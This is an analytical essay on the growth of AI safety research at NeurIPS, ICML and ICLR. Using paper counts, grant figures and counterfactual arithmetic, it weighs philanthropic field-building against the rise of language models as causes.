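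A funder has an obvious interest in crediting field-building, but critics of the field give a similar account. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes how people interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and threats to human survival merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and research reinforce each other, and that members now work throughout companies, universities and policy organizations. This kind of study can show how field-building works, but not how many papers it produced.

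### Agendas, grants and computers

Most of the grant figures below come from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a compilation of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026.

| Date | Step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, holds a conference in Puerto Rico that leads to an open letter | — |
| 2016 | Researchers at companies and universities publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | — |
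| 2016 | Open Philanthropy backs Stuart Russell's new safety center at Berkeley | $5.6 million over two years |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI general support | $30 million |
| 2017 | The Long-Term Future Fund starts making small grants | Just under $35 million in all |
| 2021 | Dan Hendrycks and colleagues publish *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | — |
| 2021 to 2023 | Open Philanthropy supports Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit | $25.4 million |
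| February to August 2022 | The FTX Future Fund, backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, makes safety grants | $18.7 million in named grants |
| February 2023 | The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opens a program on safe learning systems | $20 million over two years |
| By March 2023 | The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, offers researchers free computing | 256 A100 processors |

The two papers in the table mattered because they turned a broad worry into problems that machine learning researchers could run experiments on. The *Genealogy* traces a line from *Concrete Problems* through a 2017 method for training systems on human preferences to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Companies now routinely use this technique to train chat models. A keyword search for it and related methods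 found 25 preprints in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025.

This supports the field-building view, since an idea from a small community became standard practice. It also makes the two proposed causes harder to separate, because the same technique helped make chatbots useful enough to set off the language-model surge. But it is a poor example of what grants can achieve, because Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came in 2017, the same year as the paper, and probably paid for little of that work.

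*Unsolved Problems* shows how an agenda can spread through funding. CAIS's *Compute Cluster* says that many researchers outside industry cannot do advanced safety work, and offers them free time on CAIS's machines. It refers applicants who want to know which topics qualify to *Unsolved Problems* or to a course on machine learning safety. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, an archived page from 15 March 2023 already describes the 256-processor cluster. The cluster could therefore have contributed to the jump in safety papers at the 2024 conferences, though CAIS says only that it has supported "numerous" projects.

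On 27 February 2023, NSF called for proposals under *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a program intended to "create a community of researchers" working on safe design and on rigorous ways to reason about safety. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. Safety had to be a project's main purpose, so projects that improved it only by making a system more accurate did not qualify. The call came three months after ChatGPT's release, but an agreement between a federal agency and private funders probably took longer than that to arrange.

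The program is better evidence for growth in safety research under a broad definition than under a narrow one. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, most of which dealt with robots, self-driving cars, power systems or other autonomous systems. Only a couple were clearly about generative AI. The rules also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, while adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up a quarter of the Tracker's safety papers. NSF announced the awards in autumn 2023, after the deadline for ICLR 2024, so they can explain very little of that year's jump.

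### Whether the papers followed the money

The *Genealogy* puts Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety at $1.2 million in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Most of the 2017 spending was the OpenAI grant. Spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. From 2021 to 2024, the yearly number of safety papers at the three conferences rose twelvefold, from 31 to 370, while the main funder's spending fell by about two-thirds.

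This doesn't rule out an effect, because grants take time to produce papers. A doctoral student who got funding in 2021 might publish in 2024. But the funder, Coefficient Giving, admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to see that progress in AI had made technical safety work more valuable, and says that it is now "playing catch-up". *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* puts expected AI grants for 2026 at about $1 billion, nearly all of it too late to have affected the papers counted so far.

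Like the dates, the topics of the papers match the spending poorly. Interpretability is the Tracker's largest topic, with 657 of 2,328 safety papers, yet the *Genealogy* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. The Tracker found only nine papers on AI control (keeping a model safe to use even if it is trying to cause harm), although Redwood Research, which became the leading group on that topic, received about $32 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX.

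This contrast is only limited evidence. Redwood settled on control as its formal agenda only by 2023, so part of the money paid for other work. Interpretability researchers could also get support from companies, or from fellowships that the *Genealogy* classes as field-building. And Redwood's funders wanted safer AI more than conference papers. Coefficient Giving counts the UK AI Security Institute's current work on control as a success, which would not show up in a count of papers. Still, the contrast makes it hard to argue that funding for each topic produced that topic's growth. The case for field-building depends more on trained people and shared problems.

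The *Genealogy*'s sums are also incomplete. It gives about $3.6 million for the Long-Term Future Fund, while *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* reports more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Those grants averaged roughly $43,000, and some went to people and projects that a compiler could easily miss. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that donors gave AI safety somewhere between $450 million and $750 million in 2024. The *Genealogy* lists $764 million in individual grants for the field's whole history, including government money, so its figures are best read as minimums.

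### Organizations and staff

If field-builders made the later growth possible, a fair number of safety organizations should have existed before ChatGPT. Stephen McAleese's 2025 list of groups that do technical safety research, including company teams and university laboratories, supports this. It has 70 entries, with the equivalent of 645 full-time staff, though Apart Research appears twice with different staff numbers. Of the 69 distinct groups, 39 date from 2022 or earlier, and those 39 had about three-fifths of the staff in 2025.

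Some of those dates make the case for field-building look stronger than it is. McAleese lists Google DeepMind under 2010 and OpenAI under 2016, which is roughly when the companies began, not when they built up their present safety teams. Both companies also had other purposes. But the list includes many groups that started between 2020 and 2022 and exist mainly for safety, such as Redwood, MATS (a program that pairs new researchers with mentors) and FAR.AI.

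| People working full time on AI safety | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | about 300 | about 600 |
| Governance, policy and advocacy | about 100 | about 500 |

Technical staff at the listed organizations doubled in three years, while the Tracker's yearly count of safety papers rose from 48 to 744. These organizations could have produced all of that growth only if each staff member had published nearly eight times as many conference papers. More staff don't always produce more papers, since formal papers from safety organizations in Riedel's database fell in 2020. So most of the new papers must have come from people outside the listed organizations.

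McAleese collected the names with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from the organizations' websites. Readers objected that the list left out Chinese institutes, as well as academics who work on safety but don't call themselves safety researchers. One reader, an academic safety researcher, thought the numbers seriously understated the field. McAleese agreed that the list was missing people who split their time between safety and other work. The list covers the community that field-builders created reasonably well, but it is a poor measure of how many people do safety research.

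### Which papers have a link to the safety community

The Tracker offers more direct evidence. Its makers listed safety organizations, training programs and funders, then searched for their names on the first page and in the acknowledgments of each safety paper. A language model classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or just a mention, and picked the organization that seemed to have led the work. A company counted as the leader only if its own researchers led the paper, but a fellowship program could count even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments.

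About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with available text had a confirmed link. The makers estimate that they missed around 10 percent of affiliations, for example when researchers thanked a mentor in an appendix.

Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 papers, or about 5 percent of the safety papers. The next philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. Acknowledgments are a weak measure of what a funder achieved. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 80 grants for every paper that mentions it, and many of those grants must have paid for work that never leads to a paper at these conferences. A grant that helped someone change careers in 2019 may also go unmentioned in that person's papers from 2025.

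MATS led the most papers, with 48, followed by Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's count is probably too high relative to the others, because the model sometimes classified it as the leader when its members had only mentored or co-written the work. Counting every paper with at least one affiliated author gives a very different order, with Google DeepMind at 107, OpenAI at 74 and Anthropic at 51. DeepMind's researchers therefore contributed to at least 65 papers that other groups led.

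The list mixes charities with the companies that build the most capable models. These three companies account for between 18 and 39 percent of all linked papers, depending on how often they appear on the same papers. Someone who thinks companies do safety research mainly to sell reliable products would exclude those papers, while someone who thinks the safety community shaped the companies would include them and could cite Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI.

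Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, give some reason to think companies have motives of their own. They collected papers on generative AI from five companies and six leading US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and picked out those on safety and reliability, broadly defined.

| | All generative AI papers | Safety and reliability papers | Share |
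|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2,157 | 383 | 17.8% |
| Universities | 6,104 | 795 | 13.0% |

The companies devoted a larger share of their published research to safety than the universities did, which counts against the claim that companies neglect safety unless donors step in. But Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical advice. They suspect that business incentives explain this focus. Companies may do the safety research that improves their products and leave the rest, in which case donors could still increase research on the neglected topics.

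The companies' work is also influential. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, even though the comparison credits each institution only in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. Under ETO's still broader definition, the biggest producers of safety research are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, none of which is a safety charity.

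### How much of the growth had a link

In 2019, 5 of the Tracker's 9 safety papers had a link to a listed organization or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. The linked papers' part of the increase is:

(150 − 5) ÷ (954 − 9) = 145 ÷ 945 ≈ 15%

About 85 percent of the additional papers had no visible link to the safety community. The share with a link, about 15 percent, could be somewhat higher because some data is missing. Of the 999 safety papers from 2026, 45 could not be retrieved. If all 45 had a link, and the search missed 10 percent of the links in the other papers, that share would be about 21 percent.

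The total number of linked papers is hard to reconcile with the yearly figures. Of about 600 linked papers, about 450 date from before 2026. The makers say that the safety community published more every year, so 2024 and 2025 can each have had at most 150. At least 150 linked papers would then have to come from the 215 safety papers of 2019 through 2023, a rate of at least 70 percent, compared with 26 percent across the whole period. That isn't impossible, but the yearly figures may use a stricter test than the total does. A looser test might have attributed more of the growth to field-builders.

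The linked papers rose from about 0.2 percent of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.3 percent in 2026, a nearly sevenfold increase, although the 2019 figure comes from only five papers. The safety community's output therefore grew faster than machine learning as a whole, but much more slowly than safety research by everyone else, which went from 4 papers to 804.

One interpretation is that the campaign mattered little. On this view, funders paid for a small literature that would have stayed small if thousands of researchers had not later joined the field for unrelated reasons. If grants and fellowships had been the main cause of the growth, most of the new papers should show some connection to them.

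Field-builders can read the same figures as a success. They wanted safety to become an ordinary part of machine learning, and a subject becomes ordinary when people without special funding take it up. A linked share that stayed above half would have suggested a closed circle of grantees. Because so many researchers now come from outside, the Tracker's makers think future programs should try to improve the quality and relevance of the research instead of only adding more people.

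The links cannot show which reading is right, because some linked papers would have existed anyway. A Berkeley professor with an Open Philanthropy grant might have studied robustness with other funding, and a paper with one DeepMind co-author might have been written without that person. Field-building can also lead to papers that show no link. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads about the risks of superintelligence, and takes a job building language models. If that student later published a safety paper, its first page might not mention the campus group.

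For 2026, the number of papers that depended on field-building can be written as:

a × 150 + b × 804

Here *a* is the fraction of linked papers that would not otherwise exist, and *b* is the same fraction for unlinked papers. The values below are illustrative.

| Linked papers that depended on field-building | Unlinked papers that did | Papers due to field-building | Share of the 954 |
|---|---|---|---|
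| 50% | none | 75 | 8% |
| 100% | none | 150 | 16% |
| 50% | 25% | 276 | 29% |
| 80% | 50% | 522 | 55% |

How much of the growth field-builders caused depends mostly on the papers with no direct link to them, since there are more than five times as many of these as linked papers. If field-builders were responsible for even a fifth of the unlinked papers, they produced more papers indirectly than directly. The history of training on human preferences shows that field-building can lead to papers indirectly, but one technique is not enough to estimate how many.

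Coefficient Giving also credits progress in AI, which it says has "significantly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety". This is consistent with its claim to have started the field. The claim that field-building produced most of the growth since 2023 is harder to defend, because it is true only if many of the unlinked researchers chose safety because of earlier grants, courses and agendas, and not just because they suddenly had powerful models to study.

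## The view that the rise of language models produced the growth

Most of the researchers behind the new safety papers have no visible link to the safety community, so something else may have drawn them in. The obvious candidate is the public release of chat models. On this view, safety became a popular subject because the models failed in ways that anyone could see and repeat.

After ChatGPT's release, researchers could study misuse directly by asking a model for something dangerous, checking whether it refused, and trying again with different wording. That made safety an ordinary machine learning problem, with a model to test, a behavior to measure and a score to improve. Companies also wanted solutions, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is hard to sell. People who hold this view think any laboratory would have taken up such problems, just as many had already studied the weaknesses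 of image classifiers.

Safety researchers' methods fit this account. Silva found that 38 percent of safety papers analyze the inside of a model and 21 percent design attacks, while only about 1 percent study people and 0.8 percent use evidence from deployed systems. A university group can do most of this work with a downloadable model and some computing power, without joining a safety organization. Larger experiments cost more, and field-builders have provided free computing.

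### How fast language-model research grew

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, collected 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences. They expected a keyword list to miss some papers in such a fast-moving area, so they used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each paper by its title and abstract, with criteria for what counts as a language-model paper. They report no error rate for this classification. The table shows their yearly totals beside the safety papers that the Tracker found at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

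| Conference year | Language-model papers, 77 conferences | Safety papers, three conferences | Safety papers per 100 language-model papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 1,105 | 26 | 2.4 |
| 2021 | 1,595 | 31 | 1.9 |
| 2022 | 2,027 | 48 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 101 | 2.6 |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 370 | 5.2 |

The number of papers on language models quadrupled between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Much of that early work must have used models such as BERT, which can analyze text but can't hold a conversation. The number of papers then rose another 250 percent in two years.

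Research on language models spread unevenly across computer science. Xia and colleagues found that by 2024 language models were the subject of more than 60 percent of papers at the main language conferences, around 20 percent at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and about 10 percent in computer vision. Twenty percent of the papers at those three machine learning conferences would be about 1,780, so even if all 370 safety papers that year were about language models, they would be only about a fifth of the language-model papers. Xia and colleagues also found that researchers at these conferences concentrated on the design and efficiency of the models.

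*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) provides a count for 2025, using a different method. It covers 80,814 papers from the same three conferences plus ACL, a language conference, and CVPR, a computer vision conference. A program picked out key phrases from the papers' titles and author keywords. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a phrase containing "language model" through 2022, but the number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, or 19 percent of that year's total. This method misses papers that mention a model only by name.

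The best figure for 2026 comes from the forum count of ICLR submissions by subject area. Foundation and frontier models, the area that includes language models, was the largest, with one submission in five. The share of submissions on language models was probably well above that, since many of them listed another area, such as alignment or datasets.

Khanbayov and Kurban use the term "topical phase transition" for this pattern, in which a topic stays marginal for years and then surges at several conferences within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, followed the same pattern, rising from about 128 in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024. That was a 13-fold increase, while the Tracker's safety papers rose nearly eightfold. Philanthropists aren't credited with the growth in diffusion research, so a sudden jump is not by itself evidence of a campaign.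 But the comparison is limited, since a new technique spreads because it gives better results, whereas researchers had to decide that a model's bad behavior was worth studying.

### Whether safety only kept pace

The simplest version of this view is that a fixed fraction of language-model researchers works on safety. Safety papers and language-model papers should then grow by the same multiple. From 2019 to 2024 they did not:

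language-model papers: 7,109 ÷ 503 ≈ 14

safety papers: 370 ÷ 9 ≈ 41

On these figures, a constant ratio of safety papers to language-model papers explains only about a third of the multiple. The table shows about two safety papers for every 100 on language models each year from 2019 to 2023, but the ratio doubled in 2024. Even if safety researchers respond to the previous year's language-model papers, the ratio still rises from 5.0 in 2023 to 9.6 in 2024.

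The 41-fold figure starts from only nine papers, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Treating each year's count as a random draw gives a 95 percent range of about 21-fold to 80-fold, all above 14-fold. Missed papers could matter more than chance. If the Tracker overlooked nine papers in 2019, the true rise would be about 21-fold.

The difference in conferences is a bigger problem. Language conferences took up these models early, so their growth since 2019 may look modest beside that of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Language-model papers at those three conferences would have grown 41-fold if there were about 43 of them in 2019, or 1.6 percent of accepted papers, which is believable. Yearly totals for the three conferences alone, which Xia and colleagues' data could supply, would show whether a constant rate can explain the growth.

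A constant rate is harder to defend for 2024, because the number of language-model papers at the three conferences would have had to grow 3.7-fold in one year, twice the growth across all 77 conferences.

The size of the gap also depends on which count is used. Khanbayov and Kurban's figures imply that language-model papers grew at least 11-fold from 2022 to 2025, while the Tracker's safety papers grew 15.5-fold, from 48 to 744, so the gap is much smaller. Part of the 11-fold growth may come from authors putting a fashionable phrase in their titles, but this comparison is steadier because it starts from 48 safety papers instead of nine.

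| Period and language-model count | Growth in language-model papers | Growth in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024, Xia and colleagues | 14-fold | 41-fold |
| 2020 to 2024, Xia and colleagues | 6-fold | 14-fold |
| 2022 to 2024, Xia and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 2022 to 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban | at least 11-fold | 15.5-fold |

Safety grew faster in every comparison, by a factor of about 1.4 to 3. People who credit language models can reasonably reply that harmful answers mattered more once the public, and not just researchers, used the models, because those answers could then hurt someone, embarrass a company or attract a regulator. The fraction of language-model researchers who worked on safety should therefore have risen when the models came into wide use, with or without a campaign. The timing fits, because 2024 was the first year in which nearly all the papers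 at the three conferences were written after ChatGPT's release.

This reply is plausible, but it could explain almost any increase. If it were right, we would also expect ethics research to have grown, because chat models gave people who study stereotyping, privacy and misinformation just as much new material, and the public could see those failures too. Yet in Silva's data, ethics never rose above 7 percent of papers, and by 2025 it had fallen to 4.2 percent at the machine learning and language conferences.

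Ethics researchers also studied the new models. Silva estimates that race-focused papers on generative models rose from 1 in 2020 to 37 in 2025, when they made up about half of all race-focused papers. Language models changed what these researchers studied but didn't increase their share of the field. If language models alone caused the growth in safety research, it's not clear why ethics research grew so much less.

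Field-building could explain the difference, as could demand from companies, which may care more about stopping jailbreaks than about measuring stereotypes. A third possible explanation is that Silva's rules count attacks on chatbots as safety but attacks on image classifiers as reliability. A researcher who switches from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots therefore moves into safety, while a fairness researcher who switches to chatbots stays in ethics. Language models would then have raised the safety count partly by bringing existing work under the definition, which supports the view that they caused the growth but makes the growth less impressive.

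### Which safety topics grew

The papers' topics are better evidence for the language-model view than the total paper counts are. The table shows the approximate number of papers in each group of topics, calculated from Silva's percentages.

| Group of topics | 2020 | 2025 | Part of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking, defending, testing or constraining models | 6 (18%) | 770 (60%) | 61% |
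| Interpretability and understanding of models | 19 (55.9%) | 417 (32.5%) | 32% |
| Agent foundations | 6 (17.6%) | 8 (0.6%) | 0.2% |
| Everything else, mainly oversight and governance | 3 | 88 | 7% |

About three-fifths of the additional papers were on attacks, defenses, tests and alignment training, the topics most closely tied to chat models. Interpretability depends less on chat models, since researchers can study the inside of any neural network. Its share fell, but the number of papers on it still grew about 22-fold.

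Agent foundations is a useful comparison because researchers can work on it without a language model. Safety nonprofits had pursued it for years before ChatGPT, but the number of papers on it barely changed, even though the conferences nearly tripled in size. This suggests that support from the safety community was not enough to make a topic grow at these conferences. The evidence is limited, because there were only 37 papers in six years and many researchers in the field publish on web forums instead.

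*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives topic totals for the Tracker's papers. These totals look similar to Silva's, even though they cover different years and conferences.

| Topic | Silva, 2020 to 2025 | Tracker, 2019 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming and adversarial robustness | 549 (25.2%) | 584 (25.1%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
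| Safeguards | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Agent foundations | 37 (1.7%) | 27 (1.2%) |
| Control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 (1.3%) | 101 (4.3%) |

The first three rows account for 73 to 78 percent of the papers. A company that sells a chatbot can use nearly all of this work, because it needs to know how people will attack the product, how to train it to behave, and why it gives the answers it does. The last row covers the dangers that worried the field's early funders most. Silva, who has no wish to defend those funders' priorities, points out that catastrophic risk is central to the safety community's beliefs but nearly absent from its peer-reviewed papers. If the campaign had steered most of the growth, more of the papers should deal with the dangers the campaigners feared.

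The group in that last row is small in both counts. The counts differ partly because the Tracker put 55 papers under tests for dangerous capabilities and Silva put only 11 there. Silva had a separate topic for tests of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers, some of which the Tracker might have put under dangerous capabilities. The Tracker also includes 2026, when such work may have been more common.

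Field-builders can reply that much of this work appears outside the conferences, in company reports, preprints and blog posts. They were also interested in more than catastrophe. The agenda in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* covers robustness and monitoring as well as alignment, so a paper on defending a chatbot may be the kind of research they wanted.

They can also point to deception, dangerous capabilities and monitoring, topics on which the Tracker found essentially no papers in the early years. Ordinary product research gives people less reason to ask whether a model might be deceiving its developers, so the safety community probably deserves a good deal of credit for the work on deception. But the three topics make up 142 of the 2,328 papers, so even if field-builders were responsible for every one, the other 94 percent would still need an explanation.

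### Where the new researchers came from

If language models drew people to safety, many of the newcomers should be researchers who already worked on language. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tests the common belief that these researchers have been moving to the general machine learning conferences, using 63,000 papers on language topics from 23 conferences between 2010 and 2026. After the rise of language models, established language researchers published a larger share of their papers at general machine learning conferences, an increase of 8.6 percentage points. Their share at the main language conferences fell by about as much, even after adjusting for the growth of both fields.

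These researchers brought detailed knowledge of language models to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and most would have had no safety funder to acknowledge. The study doesn't show how many of them wrote about safety. Their move could also raise the safety count at the three conferences without adding any research, if they submitted papers there that they would once have sent elsewhere. This shift of papers between conferences can't be the whole explanation, because Silva's count includes three language conferences and shows the same jump.

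The leading institutions also changed. Xia and colleagues found that large technology companies published the most language-model papers in the early years, with Google first or second every year from 2019 to 2023. By 2024, Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. Xia and colleagues think openly available models probably helped universities catch up.

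All four universities are in Asia, while most of the big safety funders and training programs are American or British. Safety research that grew quickly where those programs had little presence would be good evidence that it didn't depend on them. ETO's figures, which use a broad definition of safety, seem to show this:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019 to 2024 | Growth in yearly output |
|---|---|---|
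| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% |

The United States, which received much of the field-building money, had the slowest growth of the ten countries with the most articles. But it started from a high level, and AI research of every kind may have grown faster elsewhere. Comparing safety's share of each country's AI research would be a fairer test. The count also uses a broad definition of safety, so it includes many articles on robustness or explainability, areas of research that field-builders never claimed to have started.

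### The sudden reversal between China and the United States

Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers shows a much larger change. At the six conferences it covers, the United States had 788 papers in 2024 and China had 322. In 2025 China had 812 and the United States had 394. HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally. That lead might explain why China would be ahead, but it doesn't explain why the two countries changed places in a single year.

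A real change of that size would be extraordinary, because the number of American papers would have had to fall by half while the conferences grew by 36 percent. The ratio of Chinese to American papers rose fivefold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold over five years in ETO's data. Xia and colleagues also found no overtaking, with the United States first and China second in language-model papers every year through 2024.

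The previous edition helps to check for a change of method. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave different country figures for the same year:

| Edition and conference year | United States | China | Chinese papers per 100 American papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition, papers from 2024 | 669 | 268 | 40 |
| 2026 edition, papers from 2024 | 788 | 322 | 41 |
| 2026 edition, papers from 2025 | 394 | 812 | 206 |

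Both countries' figures for 2024 rose by nearly a fifth between the editions, although the total stayed at 1,278 papers. HAI's team must therefore have changed how it assigned papers to countries, or filled in affiliations that were missing before. This revision shows that the country data are unstable, but it barely changed the ratio between the two countries, so it does not explain the reversal unless the team also treated the 2025 papers differently. The methods appendix to the 2026 edition describes how the team found and checked the papers, but not how it assigned them to countries.

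Swapping the American and Chinese labels by mistake would also produce something like this. With the labels exchanged, American papers would have risen by 3 percent in 2025 and Chinese papers by 22 percent, which would be unremarkable. But other countries' figures count against that explanation. Between the two editions, Singapore rose from 39 papers to 112 and Hong Kong from 46 to 98, while Germany fell from 80 to 68. An upward revision of a fifth can't account for these increases, so some of the movement toward Asia is probably real.

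The reversal is weak evidence until HAI explains it. The slower rise in ETO's data is more believable, and it still supports the idea that broadly defined safety research can grow quickly without much Western philanthropy. It is unknown whether the same is true of narrowly defined safety research, because neither Silva nor the Tracker reports results by country. The Tracker's makers have already searched the first pages of the safety papers for affiliations, so they could probably add countries easily.

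Even if a large share of the papers in the narrow count came from China, field-builders could still argue that their work contributed to the growth, since a student in Beijing can build on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as easily as one in Berkeley.

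## How the two causes could be separated

Field-building and language models can both contribute to the same research, as when a student reads *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and then tests its ideas on a chatbot. Separating their effects requires an estimate of how many safety papers the conferences would have accepted without one of the two causes, which paper counts alone can't provide. Nobody seems to have made such an estimate for AI safety, but economists have done so for medical research, and their methods could work here too.

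### What exactly to ask

The Tracker found 744 safety papers at the 2025 conferences. The effect of field-building depends on how many of these the conferences would still have accepted if nobody had deliberately paid or organized researchers to work on safety since 2015, but language models had developed exactly as they did.

The answer depends on how the question is defined. A broader definition of safety would include robustness research that field-builders never claimed to have started. If the imagined world lacks only the programs from 2022 onwards, it still has the early agendas, so field-building will seem less important. The year chosen for the comparison also matters, because a program may only have brought forward papers that others would have written later. A funder choosing next year's grants faces the narrower question of how many papers more money would add now.

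Asking the same question about language models gives four possible cases. All the numbers in this table except 744 are invented.

| Safety papers in 2025 | With the language-model surge | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With field-building | 744 | 150 |
| Without field-building | 450 | 80 |

In this example, removing field-building lowers the count by 294 papers, and removing the surge lowers it by 594. These reductions add up to 888, but removing both causes lowers the count by only 664. The difference is 224 papers that needed both causes and are therefore counted in both reductions.

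It could be true both that there would be 40 percent fewer safety papers without field-building and that there would be 80 percent fewer without the surge. There is no single correct way to divide the growth between the two causes unless they work independently, and there are good reasons to think they don't.

### Why the causes may not add up

Training models on human feedback is the clearest overlap between the two causes, since it came partly from safety research and helped make chatbots useful. Without field-building, language models might not have developed the same way. A study could avoid most of this problem by estimating what would have happened if field-building had stopped in 2021, when the method already existed. But it would then leave out the early work for which supporters of field-building claim the most credit.

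Funders also respond to interest in safety. Coefficient Giving, for example, is increasing its grants to catch up with progress in AI. If funders spend more because more people want to work on safety, grants and papers will rise together even if the grants have no effect.

Funders can create the opposite error by looking for neglected topics. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets money aside for a particular subject and invites applications. Its staff told the economist Kyle Myers that they often used these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the NIH had no active grants. A safety funder that avoids topics companies already support will also fund slow-growing ones, so its grants will look less effective than they are.

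The NIH calls are useful evidence on how hard it is to get researchers to change topics at all. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data on 453 of them from 2006 to 2009. Software compared each call with scientists' earlier papers and scored their similarity by the topics they shared, giving rare topics more weight. Myers then modeled which scientists applied, based in part on the money on offer and the number of competitors each could expect.

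Scientists mostly applied for work close to what they already did. On average, the NIH would have needed to offer about four times as much money to make up for a project being one standard deviation less similar to a scientist's earlier work. An abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year. The change in topic is small. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, and whose likely next projects include testing vaccines in monkeys against dengue or a virus related to HIV.

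Scientists' interest in a call falls steeply as their work becomes less similar to it, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being among the 1 percent of scientists whose work was most similar had about 100 times as large an effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity.

If machine learning researchers behave similarly, grants from safety funders could not have drawn many people from distant subjects. But the surge moved thousands of researchers into subjects close to safety. Someone who already runs experiments on a language model can test which requests it refuses with the same computers and much of the same code, while a biologist who changes subject may need a machine costing over $100,000. A small grant or a short course could therefore have had more effect in 2024 than in 2018. But researchers might also have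 needed less persuading by then, in which case field-building would have had less effect.

### Splitting the growth by arithmetic

A simpler exercise is to find out where in the field the growth happened. Let *S* be safety's share of all accepted papers and *L* the share of papers on language models. Let *a* be the fraction of language-model papers that are on safety, and *b* the same fraction among all other papers. Then:

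S = L·a + (1 − L)·b

Safety's share can rise because researchers write more about language models, because more of those papers are on safety, or because safety grows elsewhere. To separate these changes, start with the first product. If *L* and *a* both change, then:

change in L·a = (average a × change in L) + (average L × change in a)

The averages are over the two years. The same rule applies to the second product, where a rise in *L* reduces 1 − *L*. Adding the two gives:

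change in S = (average a − average b) × change in L
+ average L × change in a
+ (1 − average L) × change in b

No published study gives all these quantities for the three conferences. Xia and colleagues estimated *L* at around 20 percent in 2024, but they did not label safety papers, and the Tracker has no label for language-model papers. The values below are therefore illustrative, chosen to match the Tracker's shares for 2022 and 2025.

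| Quantity | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model share of papers, *L* | 10% | 40% |
| Safety rate among language-model papers, *a* | 5% | 14% |
| Safety rate among other papers, *b* | 0.56% | 0.83% |
| Safety's share of all papers, *S* | 1.0% | 6.1% |

With these values, the three parts are:

more language-model papers: (9.5% − 0.695%) × 0.30 ≈ 2.6 points

more safety work among them: 0.25 × 9 points ≈ 2.3 points

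more safety work elsewhere: 0.75 × 0.27 points ≈ 0.2 points

The growth of language-model research accounts for about half of the 5.1-point rise. But 40 percent may be too high for 2025, since it is twice the measured figure for 2024. If *L* was 25 percent instead, *a* would have to be about 22 percent to produce the same total:

| Part of the rise | If *L* reached 40% | If *L* reached 25% |
|---|---|---|
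| More language-model papers | 2.6 points | 1.9 points |
| More safety work among them | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |
| More safety work elsewhere | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Using averages also hides how much the changes depend on each other. In the first example, safety's share would have risen by only 1.3 points if *L* alone had changed, and by 1.1 points if only the two safety rates had. The other 2.6 points, about half of the total, come from applying a higher safety rate to more language-model papers. The formula splits these points equally between the two changes, but that is only a convention.

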